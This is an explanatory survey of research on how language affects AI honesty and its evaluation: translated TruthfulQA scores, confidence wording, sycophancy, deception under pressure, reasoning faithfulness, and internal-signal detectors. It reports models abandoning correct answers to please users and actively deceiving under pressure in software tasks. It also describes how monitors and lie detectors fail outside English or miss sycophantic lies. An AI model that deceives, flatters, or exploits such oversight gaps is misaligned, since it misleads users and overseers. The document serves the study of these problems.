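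Many of the questions assume an American or at least an English-speaking reader. One is about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US, and another is about who said "I cannot tell a lie", which legend attributes to George Washington. The team kept this content so that every language would have the same items. Most of the proverbs had no established equivalent, so translators translated them literally, including the one about eating an apple a day. They also added "in English" to a question about what "coma" originally stood for, since the supposed acronym works only in English. An earlier analysis classed 288 questions as universal, such as why chameleons change colour, and the other 529 as dependent on time or context. At most 529 questions are therefore specific to America, but the analysis doesn't show how many are.

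A model may be less likely to repeat a misconception in Basque if that misconception circulates mainly in English. A question about it would then be an easier test in Basque of whether the model avoids repeating falsehoods, or a test of the model's knowledge of American folklore.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families in three ways. Human raters judged four of the models' written answers to 100 questions in each language. An AI judge that the team had fine-tuned on rated answers assessed answers to all 817 questions. The third method was multiple choice, in which a model writes nothing and its score is the true answers' share of the probability it assigns to all the listed answers. The table shows average scores for the three instruction-tuned models (trained to follow users' requests) that were tested in all three ways.

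| Method | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 69.0 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 48.0 |
| AI judge | 75.4 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 57.4 |
| Multiple choice | 58.1 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 52.4 |

Human raters scored Basque answers 21 points below English ones, and the AI judge scored them 18 points below. With multiple choice, the gap is under 6 points, and Galician scores slightly higher than English. A developer who relied on multiple choice would miss most of the difference that human raters found.

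Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are smaller than they had expected. This seems to understate the gap for instruction-tuned models, the kind people talk to. The AI judge's average across all six falls from 76.5% in English to 55.1% in Basque. The drop is 11 points for the largest Gemma model and 30 for the smaller Llama 3.1.

The gap looks smaller when the average includes the six base models, which have had no such training. These models often answered "I have no comment" in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, and TruthfulQA counts that as truthful. Human raters found 36% of one base model's English answers truthful and 98% informative, compared with 60% and 71% of its Galician answers. Galician's lead disappears if only answers that are both truthful and informative count. Assuming every uninformative answer was rated truthful, these make up 34% of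 the English answers and 31% of the Galician ones.

The AI judge agreed with human raters fairly well, with a kappa of 0.70 to 0.75 in four languages and 0.60 in Basque. Its training data included machine translations in all the target languages. When the same model was trained on English alone, its kappa was 0.68 in English and 0.48 in Basque. An older English-trained judge fell from 0.71 in English to 0.20 in Basque.

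When the team replaced the professional translations with ones by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average scores changed by about a point or less in every language. Around 100 of the 817 verdicts changed in each comparison, often because of a synonym, but these changes roughly cancelled out. Machine translation is therefore good enough for ranking models on this test, at least in languages that the translating model handles well. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model gets a particular question right.

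### Certain and hedged phrases

Scoring an answer as true or false also leaves out how confidently it is worded. When the largest Gemma model was asked who wrote a line about finding peace, its English answer was that people often attribute the line to Virginia Woolf but that there is no definitive proof. Its Spanish answer attributed the line to Woolf without that caveat, and its Basque answer named the psychologist Abraham Maslow.

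Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured such differences for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, using 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Because models rarely express confidence unprompted, each prompt included ten example answers, half with phrases of certainty and half with uncertainty. Speakers of each language then sorted the phrases in GPT-4o's answers into weak ("I think"), moderate ("most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure").

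GPT-4o used strong phrases in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. Linguists have documented a broadly similar pattern in human speakers, who hedge more in Japanese than in English and less in German and Mandarin.

Rathi and colleagues report that confident phrases accompany wrong answers more often in other languages than in English, but the models are also less accurate in those languages. The table gives both error rates as percentages.

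| Model and answers | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers | 19.0 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o, strong phrases | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all answers | 33.3 | 42.5 | 65.5 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong phrases | 35.6 | 42.8 | 66.4 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all answers | 40.6 | 62.8 | 77.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strong phrases | 38.0 | 62.7 | 76.8 | 69.6 |

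GPT-4o's strong phrases carry some information in every language, since they come with about 7 or 8 fewer errors per hundred answers. The Llama models' strong phrases carry almost none, in English or elsewhere. So the phrases mean roughly as much, or as little, in each language, and the higher rate of confident errors comes mostly from knowing less. (The German figures for Llama look odd. The smaller model was right on only 23% of questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so something in the prompt or the answer format probably went wrong.)

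The harm a confident error does depends on the reader. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilinguals for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants decided whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Each did 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices in both.

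Participants relied on strong phrases 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on weak and moderate phrases more in Japanese than in English. Japanese readers therefore partly discount hedges, so hedging more often protects them less than one would expect.

The Japanese result may also reflect how annotators used the rating scale. They rated phrases from 1 to 7, and a rating of 1 or 2 put a phrase in the weak group. If Japanese annotators gave lower ratings than English annotators to equally confident phrases, more Japanese phrases would be grouped as weak. The phrases in every group would also be more confident than those in the matching English group, so readers would rely on them more. Rathi and colleagues found this pattern. Ruling out this explanation would require the same bilinguals to rate the phrases in both languages.

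Rathi and colleagues multiply readers' reliance on strong phrases by GPT-4o's error rate after such phrases. The product is 7.5% in English, 8.7% in French, 9.6% in German and 11.7% in Japanese. GPT-4o's errors account for more of the gap between Japanese and English than readers' reliance does. The error rate is 1.32 times as high in Japanese as in English, while reliance is 1.19 times as high. The product doesn't include how often each kind of phrase occurs, which matters in a language where most phrases are weak. The overall risk would be the sum of the products for weak, moderate and strong phrases, each weighted by that kind of phrase's share of the answers.

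Some of the overconfidence may start with the people who rate answers for training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier English-only study, traced it to training on human preferences and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Rathi and colleagues suggest that such habits could spread from English to a model's other languages.

### Confidence as a number

Expressing confidence as a number avoids part of this problem, because 90% is the same figure in Japanese and English. A model is *calibrated* if its stated or internal probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence in Swahili are right, the model is overconfident in Swahili by 30 percentage points.

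*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises two of the older studies that found worse calibration outside English. Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found larger calibration errors in low-resource languages and in languages unlike English. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that question-answering models were generally less well calibrated outside English, though calibrating them with examples in several languages partly corrected this.

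*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them more confident, but no more accurate, in low-resource languages that the training data did not include. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, reduced this overconfidence.

This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if uniform. With a few hundred labelled answers, a developer can learn, for example, that answers the model gives with 90% confidence in Swahili are right only 60% of the time, and adjust the figure. But if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, no adjustment can separate them. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested four models and found that confidence scores for low-resource languages had AUROCs of only about 0.51 to 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than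 guessing. Developers should therefore report both calibration and AUROC for each language.

### Giving in to the user or not knowing

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. It is a failure of honesty if the model had the right answer and dropped it to agree with the user. In a language the model handles poorly, it may agree only because it had no answer of its own.

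Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, 2026) gave three models 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism in six languages. Each prompt attributed the opinion to a friend and asked for the model's stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 opinions in Arabic and 63 in English. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 in Arabic and 11 in English.

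These figures show that a model's stance depends on the language, but not that it is flattering anyone. A model could agree more often in Arabic because Arabic texts on these subjects express different views. To distinguish flattery from a difference in views, researchers could present each opinion and its opposite and count how often the model agrees with both. The wording of the translations may matter too. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 123 opinions in Spanish and 7 in Portuguese, and it is hard to think of a cultural difference that would explain such a gap.

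In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a much larger study, covering 38 languages. They paired each user message with two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that declined or disagreed, and recorded which reply had the higher probability under each of six open models, after adjusting for length. The table shows how often it was the agreeing reply. The last column covers languages such as Khmer and Lao, which hardly appear in instruction-training data.

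| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training collapses in these languages, but most of their numbers are also what we would expect if the models just understood less. A model that understood nothing would prefer each reply about half the time. Suppose Qwen understands a fifth of the items in the last column, agrees with 26% of those, as it does in high-resource languages, and picks at random on the rest. Its rate would be 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 45%, which is the rate they measured. The increase was also nearly the same for neutral and dangerous topics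 (18 and 20 points for Qwen), which fits poor comprehension well.

Random choice cannot explain agreement rates above 50%, and several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Those models may tend to agree with the opinion in a message, or the agreeing replies may contain words that are easier to predict in those languages. Scoring the same replies after a message that expresses no opinion would help distinguish these explanations.

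Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tested more directly whether a model would write an agreeing reply. They asked each model a multiple-choice question, noted whether its answer was right, and then challenged the answer in the same language without proposing another. The challenges included "That is incorrect" and an appeal to what most people think. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini on 100 TruthfulQA questions per language.

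| | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, right at first | 70% | 65% | 61% | 63% | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen, right answers abandoned | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT, right at first | 79% | 77% | 80% | 73% | 77% | 76% |
| GPT, right answers abandoned | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Qwen was both most accurate and most likely to give in when tested in English. An English-only test would have overstated its sycophancy in Japanese sixfold. Language made little difference for GPT-5.4 mini. All six languages have plenty of training text, so these results don't contradict a rise in sycophancy for Khmer or Lao, but they show that models are not always least sycophantic in English.

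Translation may also have changed how forceful the challenge sounds. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 39% of its right answers when the user flatly said they were wrong, but only 13% to 17% under the other three kinds of pressure. If wording matters that much, a Japanese challenge that sounds milder than the English one could explain part of Qwen's steadiness.

Pokharel and Agrawal separately count the cases in which a model changed an answer that was already wrong, which they call "uninformed deference". For Llama 3.1 8B, these made up 41% of all TruthfulQA trials, compared with 23% in which it abandoned a right answer. Calling uninformed deference a failure seems harsh. When a user objects to a wrong answer, the model should reconsider, and it has more reason to do so in Japanese if its answers in that language are often wrong.

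### Lying under pressure

Tests of outright lying provide even less evidence about language. Ren and colleagues tested models in English, and none of those they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the test's scenarios as ranging from widely known facts to invented statistics and disinformation on request.

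*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) compares Chinese and English prompts using 5,040 responses from seven models doing software tasks, some with a promised reward and some under pressure. Pressure raised the rate of what the paper calls active deception from 50% to 68% on average, and from 2.5% to 55% for GPT-5.5. Chinese and English prompts gave similar rates overall, but some models differed a lot between the two. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a developer needs the figures for the model in use. Chinese and English are also two of the best-resourced languages, so the result can't be assumed to hold for Hindi or Yoruba.

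If Ren and colleagues' test is translated, the neutral questions have to be in the same language as the prompts that apply pressure. A model may answer "2016" to a neutral question in English and "2015" to the same question in Hindi. If it then writes "2015" in Hindi under pressure, that matches its neutral answer in Hindi, but comparing it with the English answer would wrongly count it as a lie.

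Weak knowledge can also make a model look more honest than it is. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 scenarios in English and 1,000 in Hindi. In English it has a stable belief in 900 scenarios and lies in 400 of them. In Hindi it has a stable belief in only 500 and lies in 200 of them. Over all scenarios, it lies 40% of the time in English and 20% in Hindi, so it looks much more honest in Hindi. But among the scenarios where it has a stable belief, the rates are 44% and 40%. A multilingual version of the test should report both rates and the number of scenarios without a stable belief.

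### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who oversee them read it for signs of dishonesty. Reading it helps only if the reasoning affects the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness, a word they also use for the unrelated property of being supported by a source. They usually test it by damaging the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

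Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave models school maths problems in 11 languages and made them reason in the language of the question. They then changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning. One 32-billion-parameter model adopted the wrong number in 12% of English cases and in 40% to 61% of cases in the other ten languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their reasoning outside English, which holds for this model but not for all of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed the error in 52% of English cases and 33% of Swahili ones, and the two Qwen3 models rarely followed it in any language.

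*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A model can ignore a mistake in its reasoning if it can recall the answer, but otherwise it has to follow the reasoning. The differences between languages should therefore be large for knowledge questions, because models know less in low-resource languages, and small for maths and logic, where models need to work out the answer in any language.

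Researchers tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,347 questions in eight languages. Replacing one word of a model's reasoning with its opposite noticeably lowered the probability of the original answer for 4% of knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. For maths and logic questions, the average effect on the answer's probability did not depend on how much text existed in the language.

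The Yoruba figure needs some caution because the models produced usable reasoning and an answer for only 35% of Yoruba questions, compared with 97% in English. Resck and colleagues therefore also looked at items with usable output in both languages. On knowledge questions, the altered word changed the answer in Yoruba alone 80 times and in English alone 9 times. On maths and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40. Differences in which questions the models answered therefore don't fully explain the contrast. But the contrast shrank in stricter comparisons, and Yoruba and Swahili account for most of the spread in language resources.

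A model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers depended on the reasoning. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in languages with lower average confidence (a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages), but within a language, less confident answers depended on it no more than the others did. An overseer therefore can't identify the Yoruba answers that depend on the reasoning by looking for those with low confidence.

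Resck and colleagues suggest that reading a model's reasoning may be most informative in low-resource languages, where people have checked it least. That may well be right for knowledge questions. But even when an answer depends on the written reasoning, the reasoning can omit other influences, such as a tendency to please the user, and their experiment does not test for such omissions. Larger models may also be good enough at Yoruba to behave as they do in English.

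Asking for the explanation in English has its own drawback. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) had models solve natural language inference problems in other languages and point to the words that justified each verdict. When Qwen 2.5 7B explained its Bengali verdicts in English instead of Bengali, the overlap between the words it chose and the words people had marked rose from 0.375 to 0.507. For Hindi, switching to English explanations lowered the measure of how much the verdict depends on the chosen words from 0.719 to 0.461. An English-speaking reviewer would probably find the English explanations more convincing, although they are less accurate about what led the model to its verdict.

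## Do detectors that read a model's internal signals carry over?

Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty, either in a model's internal numerical activity or in how much its answers vary when it gets the same question several times. They don't need someone who knows the language, as reading a model's reasoning does, or a source text to compare the answer with, as a verifier does. If uncertainty looks the same inside a model in every language, developers could build one detector in English and use it for all languages.

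### Three detectors

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B for the capital of Irion County, Texas. The model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but gave Albemarle in Hindi, Harbor Beach in Bengali and Erie, Pennsylvania in Urdu. They tested how well three detectors catch such errors.

A *hidden-state classifier* predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Developers ask the model a few thousand questions, label each answer right or wrong, and save the activations at a fixed point. They then train a small classifier on those activations and labels. Datta and colleagues used the final layer's activations at the first token of the answer, training the classifier on 80% of the questions and testing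 it on the rest.

*SelfCheckGPT* relies on models repeating what they know and varying what they make up. The model gives its most likely answer, then answers the same question 20 more times with more randomness. The version in this study measures how probable the words of the first answer are, judging by the 20 samples:

score = 1 − exp(−average negative log-probability)

The exponential is a kind of average probability. If the answer's words have an average probability of 0.8 in the samples, the score is 0.2, and if it is 0.1, the score is 0.9. A high score is therefore a warning. (Datta and colleagues describe a high score as a sign of consistency, which is the reverse of what their formula gives.)

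*Semantic entropy* also uses 20 samples but groups them by meaning, so that "Mertzon" and "The capital is Mertzon" count as one answer. A multilingual model converts each sample into a vector, and samples with similar enough vectors form a group. If *p* is the share of probability in each group, then

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

With 90% in one group and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. With five equal groups it is 1.61, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

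Only the classifier looks inside the model, and only the classifier needs labelled answers for training.

### Four models and five languages

Datta and colleagues built a set of factual questions, mTREx, by having GPT-4o mini translate about 7,400 English questions on capitals, countries and official languages into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Speakers of the four languages checked 600 translations and found about 90% correct. The researchers also used about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a translated exam benchmark that does not cover Urdu. They tested Mistral 7B and 24B and Llama 8B and 70B. The table gives averages over the four models, with AUROC multiplied by 100.

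| Questions and measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: correct answers (%) | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| Capitals: classifier trained in the same language | 79 | 75 | 71 | 74 | 70 |
| Capitals: classifier trained in English | 79 | 66 | 56 | 53 | 54 |
| Capitals: classifier trained in all five | 78 | 73 | 70 | 73 | 69 |
| Humanities exam: correct answers (%) | 66 | 56 | 46 | 42 | – |
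| Humanities exam: classifier trained in the same language | 79 | 75 | 66 | 62 | – |
| Humanities exam: classifier trained in English | 79 | 73 | 62 | 60 | – |

Accuracy on the three kinds of factual question averaged 49% to 66% lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language lost at most 11% of their AUROC. A classifier trained only in English did much worse. The version that reads the model's attention component lost 20% to 38% of its AUROC in the other four languages. An AUROC of 50 is equivalent to guessing, so a fall from 80 to 52 leaves a classifier barely better than chance. Training on all the languages together recovered most of the loss.

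Datta and colleagues conclude that classifiers on internal signals beat the two sampling methods in every language. That holds for classifiers trained in the language being tested, but not always for one trained in English. Semantic entropy beat the English-trained classifier in the table on all three kinds of factual question in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu (59 against 54 on capitals questions in Urdu), though the English-trained classifier was ahead on the exam questions. A developer with no labelled Urdu answers would therefore have done better with semantic entropy on factual questions.

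### Is detecting an error easier than answering?

Datta and colleagues suggest that detectors keep working across languages because their task is simpler. A model writing Urdu has to choose among many thousands of tokens, most of them rare in its training data, while a detector chooses between "right" and "wrong" in any language. As evidence, they compare entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread across the options. On country questions, the entropy of Mistral 24B's first token rose from 0.30 in English to 1.05 in Urdu, while the detector's rose only from 0.30 to 0.34.

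The explanation is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. On capitals, the same classifier's entropy more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.46. On official languages, Llama 8B's first-token entropy was lower in Hindi than in English (0.36 against 0.74), yet it got 44% right in Hindi and 70% in English. A model or detector with low entropy is confident but can still be wrong. The English-trained classifier also makes a simple two-way choice, but it fails.

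The exam questions are a harder test of the claim. On the humanities questions, the models' accuracy fell from 66% in English to 42% in Bengali. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so their lead over guessing fell from 41 points to 17. The detector's lead over guessing fell from 29 points to 12, which is also a 59% drop. Lucky guesses may explain much of the detector's loss, since they look the same inside the model as unlucky ones. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, a detector that perfectly separates knowing from guessing would reach an AUROC of 91 at the English accuracy and only 77 at the Bengali accuracy.

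### A ratio that hides the direction of change

To compare the two losses, Datta and colleagues introduce the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio, or TPHR. For a language *L* it is

TPHR(*L*) = log₁₀( |accuracy in English − accuracy in *L*| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in *L*| )

TPHR is 0 when accuracy and the detector's AUROC change by the same number of points, and 1 when accuracy changes ten times as much. On Bengali capitals, Mistral 24B's accuracy fell from 80 to 29 while the detector's AUROC rose from 76 to 77, so the ratio is 51 to 1 and TPHR is 1.71.

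The detector improved slightly here, but TPHR would be the same if its AUROC had dropped to 75. The ratio is also very sensitive to noise when its denominator is small, so the plain AUROCs are easier to interpret. When the researchers repeated this experiment with 20 random splits of the questions, the AUROC averaged 74.2 in English and 73.7 in Bengali. That turns the one-point gain into a half-point loss and would raise TPHR to about 2.0.

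### Wrong labels and misleading accuracy

The labels are less reliable outside English. A program marked an answer to a factual question correct if it contained the exact text of the reference answer. Human checks of 750 answers from Llama 70B matched the program's labels in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in the other languages. Most of the errors outside English were correct answers marked wrong, often because of a different spelling, as with Kingstown in Bengali. In English, the program marked some wrong answers correct, such as one that named Hancock as the capital of Houghton County and passed because it contained the word "Houghton".

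For questions about official languages asked in Bengali, the grading program was right in only 78% of 50 checked cases. Llama 70B's measured accuracy on these questions was 40%. If all the program's errors were correct answers marked wrong, the model's true accuracy would be around 62%, and the drop from English would be 25 points instead of 47.

These labeling errors could make a detector look better. If a model always spells a city's name differently from the reference, every such answer is marked wrong, and a classifier trained on those labels can learn to flag that spelling. It would then score well for flagging correct answers.

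An English cut-off may also fail in another language. Datta and colleagues give an invented example in which English scores centre on −5 for wrong answers and 5 for right ones, while Urdu scores centre on 10 for wrong answers and −10 for right ones. An English cut-off at 0 would misclassify almost every Urdu answer. The AUROC would also fall close to 0, because the order of the scores is reversed. A simple shift in scores is harder to notice. If Urdu scores centred on 3 for wrong answers and 13 for right ones, the AUROC would be nearly perfect, but the English cut-off would accept almost every wrong answer.

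Even a same-language detector can be of little use at its own cut-off. On country questions in Urdu, the classifier was right about Mistral 7B's answers 95% of the time. But only 5% of those answers were correct, so labeling every answer wrong would have been just as accurate.

### Why the English classifier fails

Results on the exam questions suggest that the first token of the answer may matter. On those questions, detectors trained only in English scored 2 to 5 AUROC points lower than detectors trained in the same language as the test. On questions about capital cities in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the gap was 15 points or more. The exam instructions asked for one of the letters A to D first in every language, so the first token was nearly always one of the same four. For the factual questions, the first token was the start of a name in another script.

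The final layer mostly encodes the next token. A classifier that reads it could learn that answers starting with "United" are usually right, which wouldn't help when the answer starts with "Vereinigte". The results on German country questions fit this explanation. A classifier trained in German scored 90 on them and one trained in English only 57, although the two languages share a script. Testing on countries that never appear as answers in the training questions would show how much of the 90 comes from memorised names. For three of the models, averaging the activations over the first ten tokens raised the English-trained classifier's score from 55 to 69 on Urdu country questions but made no difference on Hindi capitals.

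### Two more optimistic results

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) report much higher scores in *MultiHaluDet*. Their detector computes statistics such as the size and spread of activations at 32 layers, and feeds these to a neural network and then to six further classifiers. With Mistral 7B on HaluEval, a set of right and wrong responses, AUROC was 98.4 in English, 96.2 in French, 89.1 in Bengali and 78.5 in Amharic. The best earlier method's AUROC fell from 95.4 in English to 62.3 in Amharic.

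These figures show that a detector can perform much worse in a low-resource language, even with plenty of training data. They are weaker evidence that a detector transfers from English, because it is unclear from the description whether this one was trained on the other languages. Also, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the answers from existing English ones, so the model did not write them itself. In the second test set, the right answers were reference answers and the wrong ones came from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, so a detector could partly rely on the difference in style.

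In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) tested classifiers on Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English that many Indians type. On Hinglish answers from three models, English-trained classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94, and Hindi-trained classifiers reached 0.94 to 0.99. The models answered from a passage, so this test is closer to a grounding check than the questions about capitals. Each classifier used the layer that had worked best in training, usually a middle one, which may help transfer.

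But the Hinglish questions are the same Hindi questions with words replaced, so the Hindi-trained classifiers had already seen every test question in Hindi. The labels look doubtful too. By these labels, Mistral 7B gave a faithful answer to 61% of the English questions but to only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often reply in English to questions in other languages, so they told the models not to. Singh's prompt has no such instruction, and an English reply shares no words with the Hindi reference answer, so many of the "hallucinations" may be correct answers written in English.

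### Is there one direction for truth?

A classifier can succeed without showing us what it has learned to detect, so researchers have looked for something simpler, a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found evidence of such a direction in sufficiently large models.

Classifiers trained on statements like "Berlin is the capital of Germany" often failed on negated ones like "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced this to a second direction in the model's internal signals. The first direction separates true from false in general, while the second reverses when a statement contains a negation. A detector using both classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. A reader of a summary on the Alignment Forum asked whether the general direction might fail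 on French text. The reply was that it had held up on new topics and kinds of statement, but that many more such tests were needed.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that classifiers for detecting negation transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of the four languages tested. This should help with the correction for negation, but it only partly answers the question, because detecting negation is much easier than detecting a falsehood.

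The most direct evidence on detecting truth comes from Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*. They asked eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters to judge 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. The models' verdicts had an average AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. Simple classifiers on the models' activations reached 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. For Llama 3B in Arabic, the verdicts were close to chance (0.523), while the classifier reached 0.871. Apparently, the activations contained much of the information needed to judge the claims, but the model did not use it in its verdicts.

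Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the truth direction in each language is a rotated copy of the English one. For example, English claims might differ in their first coordinate, with true ones at 2 and false ones at −2, while Arabic claims differ only in their second, with true ones at 7 and false ones at 3. A detector that uses only the first coordinate can't tell true Arabic claims from false ones, even though the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Centring the Arabic activations and rotating them by 90 degrees moves the true claims to 2 and the false ones to −2 on the first coordinate, matching the English.

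The researchers estimated such a shift and rotation from 750 claims in both languages and applied them at up to three layers. On 750 other claims, the average gap to English shrank from 0.046 to 0.011, and the AUROC of Llama 3B's verdicts in Arabic rose to 0.841. Rotation preserves all distances, so it cannot add information. When the researchers shuffled the pairs of English claims and translations, AUROC fell well below its starting value, so the gain depends on pairing claims that have the same meaning.

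This is a good explanation for the main result of Datta and colleagues. A classifier trained in Bengali learns the Bengali direction, while one trained in English uses the wrong direction. But the explanation is incomplete, because rotation left Mistral 7B at 0.674 in Arabic and DeepSeek 67B at 0.658. The two smallest models also account for most of the original gap, which averages only 0.02 for the other six. The accuracy figures use a separate cut-off for each language, so the study also does not test an English cut-off on other languages.

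Detectors can also fail to transfer between tasks, not just between languages. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that classifiers trained on one task often fail on another and that most of their directions are nearly unrelated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that the direction also depends on the layer, the type of task and the wording of the instructions. Before attributing a detector's failure in Urdu to the language, researchers should check how well a detector trained on English statements about capital cities does on English exam questions.

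### Detecting errors and detecting deception

A model that gives Erie as the capital of Irion County is probably ignorant rather than lying. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2024) reserve "lying" for false statements that a model makes when it has an incentive to, despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth. None of the multilingual experiments above gave the models such an incentive, so they are evidence about detecting errors, mostly factual ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that grounding, too, is a different target for these classifiers.

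Uncertainty detectors can miss deception. If a model has learned the right year but gives a wrong one because the user would prefer it, it may give the same wrong year in all 20 samples. Semantic entropy is then zero, and SelfCheckGPT detects no disagreement.

A truth direction might do better, since the model still represents the right answer somewhere. Bürger and colleagues report about the same accuracy on lies that a model told in role-play scenarios as on simple statements. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that classifiers which transferred well among five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B failed to detect sycophantic lies. Classifiers trained on another kind of lie scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so they got them backwards more often than not. The sycophancy direction was closer to the others before chat training than after it.

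If a detector can miss a lie because the motive changes, its ability to spot false statements about capital cities in Bengali is weak evidence that it can spot lies in Bengali. A proper test would repeat the pressure test of Ren and colleagues in Bengali and check whether a detector trained on English lies catches the Bengali ones. The test would also need to include honest mistakes, because a detector that only reacts to the model's weaker Bengali could otherwise appear to detect lies.

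## What happens when one check is used worldwide, and what do overseers do about language?

A company that runs one grounding check on a chatbot's answers in every language usually tracks the share of answers the check flags in each language. That share depends on both how often answers lack support and the check's errors, so it may barely change even when the chatbot gets much worse.

Suppose the check has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 in English, where 10% of answers are unsupported. In another language 20% are unsupported, and the check's sensitivity is only 0.7, with the same specificity. These are the results for 1,000 answers in each language:

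| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 100 | 200 |
| Unsupported answers flagged | 90 | 140 |
| Supported answers flagged by mistake | 90 | 80 |
| All flagged answers | 180 | 220 |
| Unsupported answers that reach users | 10 | 60 |

The chatbot gives unsupported answers twice as often in the second language as in English, but the share of answers flagged rises only from 18% to 22%. Unsupported answers reach users six times as often. If the check's sensitivity in the second language were 0.5, it would flag exactly 18% of answers in both languages, and the company would see no difference. Pooling the languages also hides the problem. With nine English answers for every one in the second language, the check flags 18.4% of the total.

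### Correcting the flagged rate

The flagged share is made up of unsupported answers that the check catches and supported ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second language this is (0.22 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.6, or 20%, the correct rate. A company that has measured its check only in English would use 0.9 for sensitivity and get 0.12 / 0.8, or 15%, so it would notice only half of the increase from 10% to 20%.

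Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. Developers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers that people have labelled, called a calibration set. They then report a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

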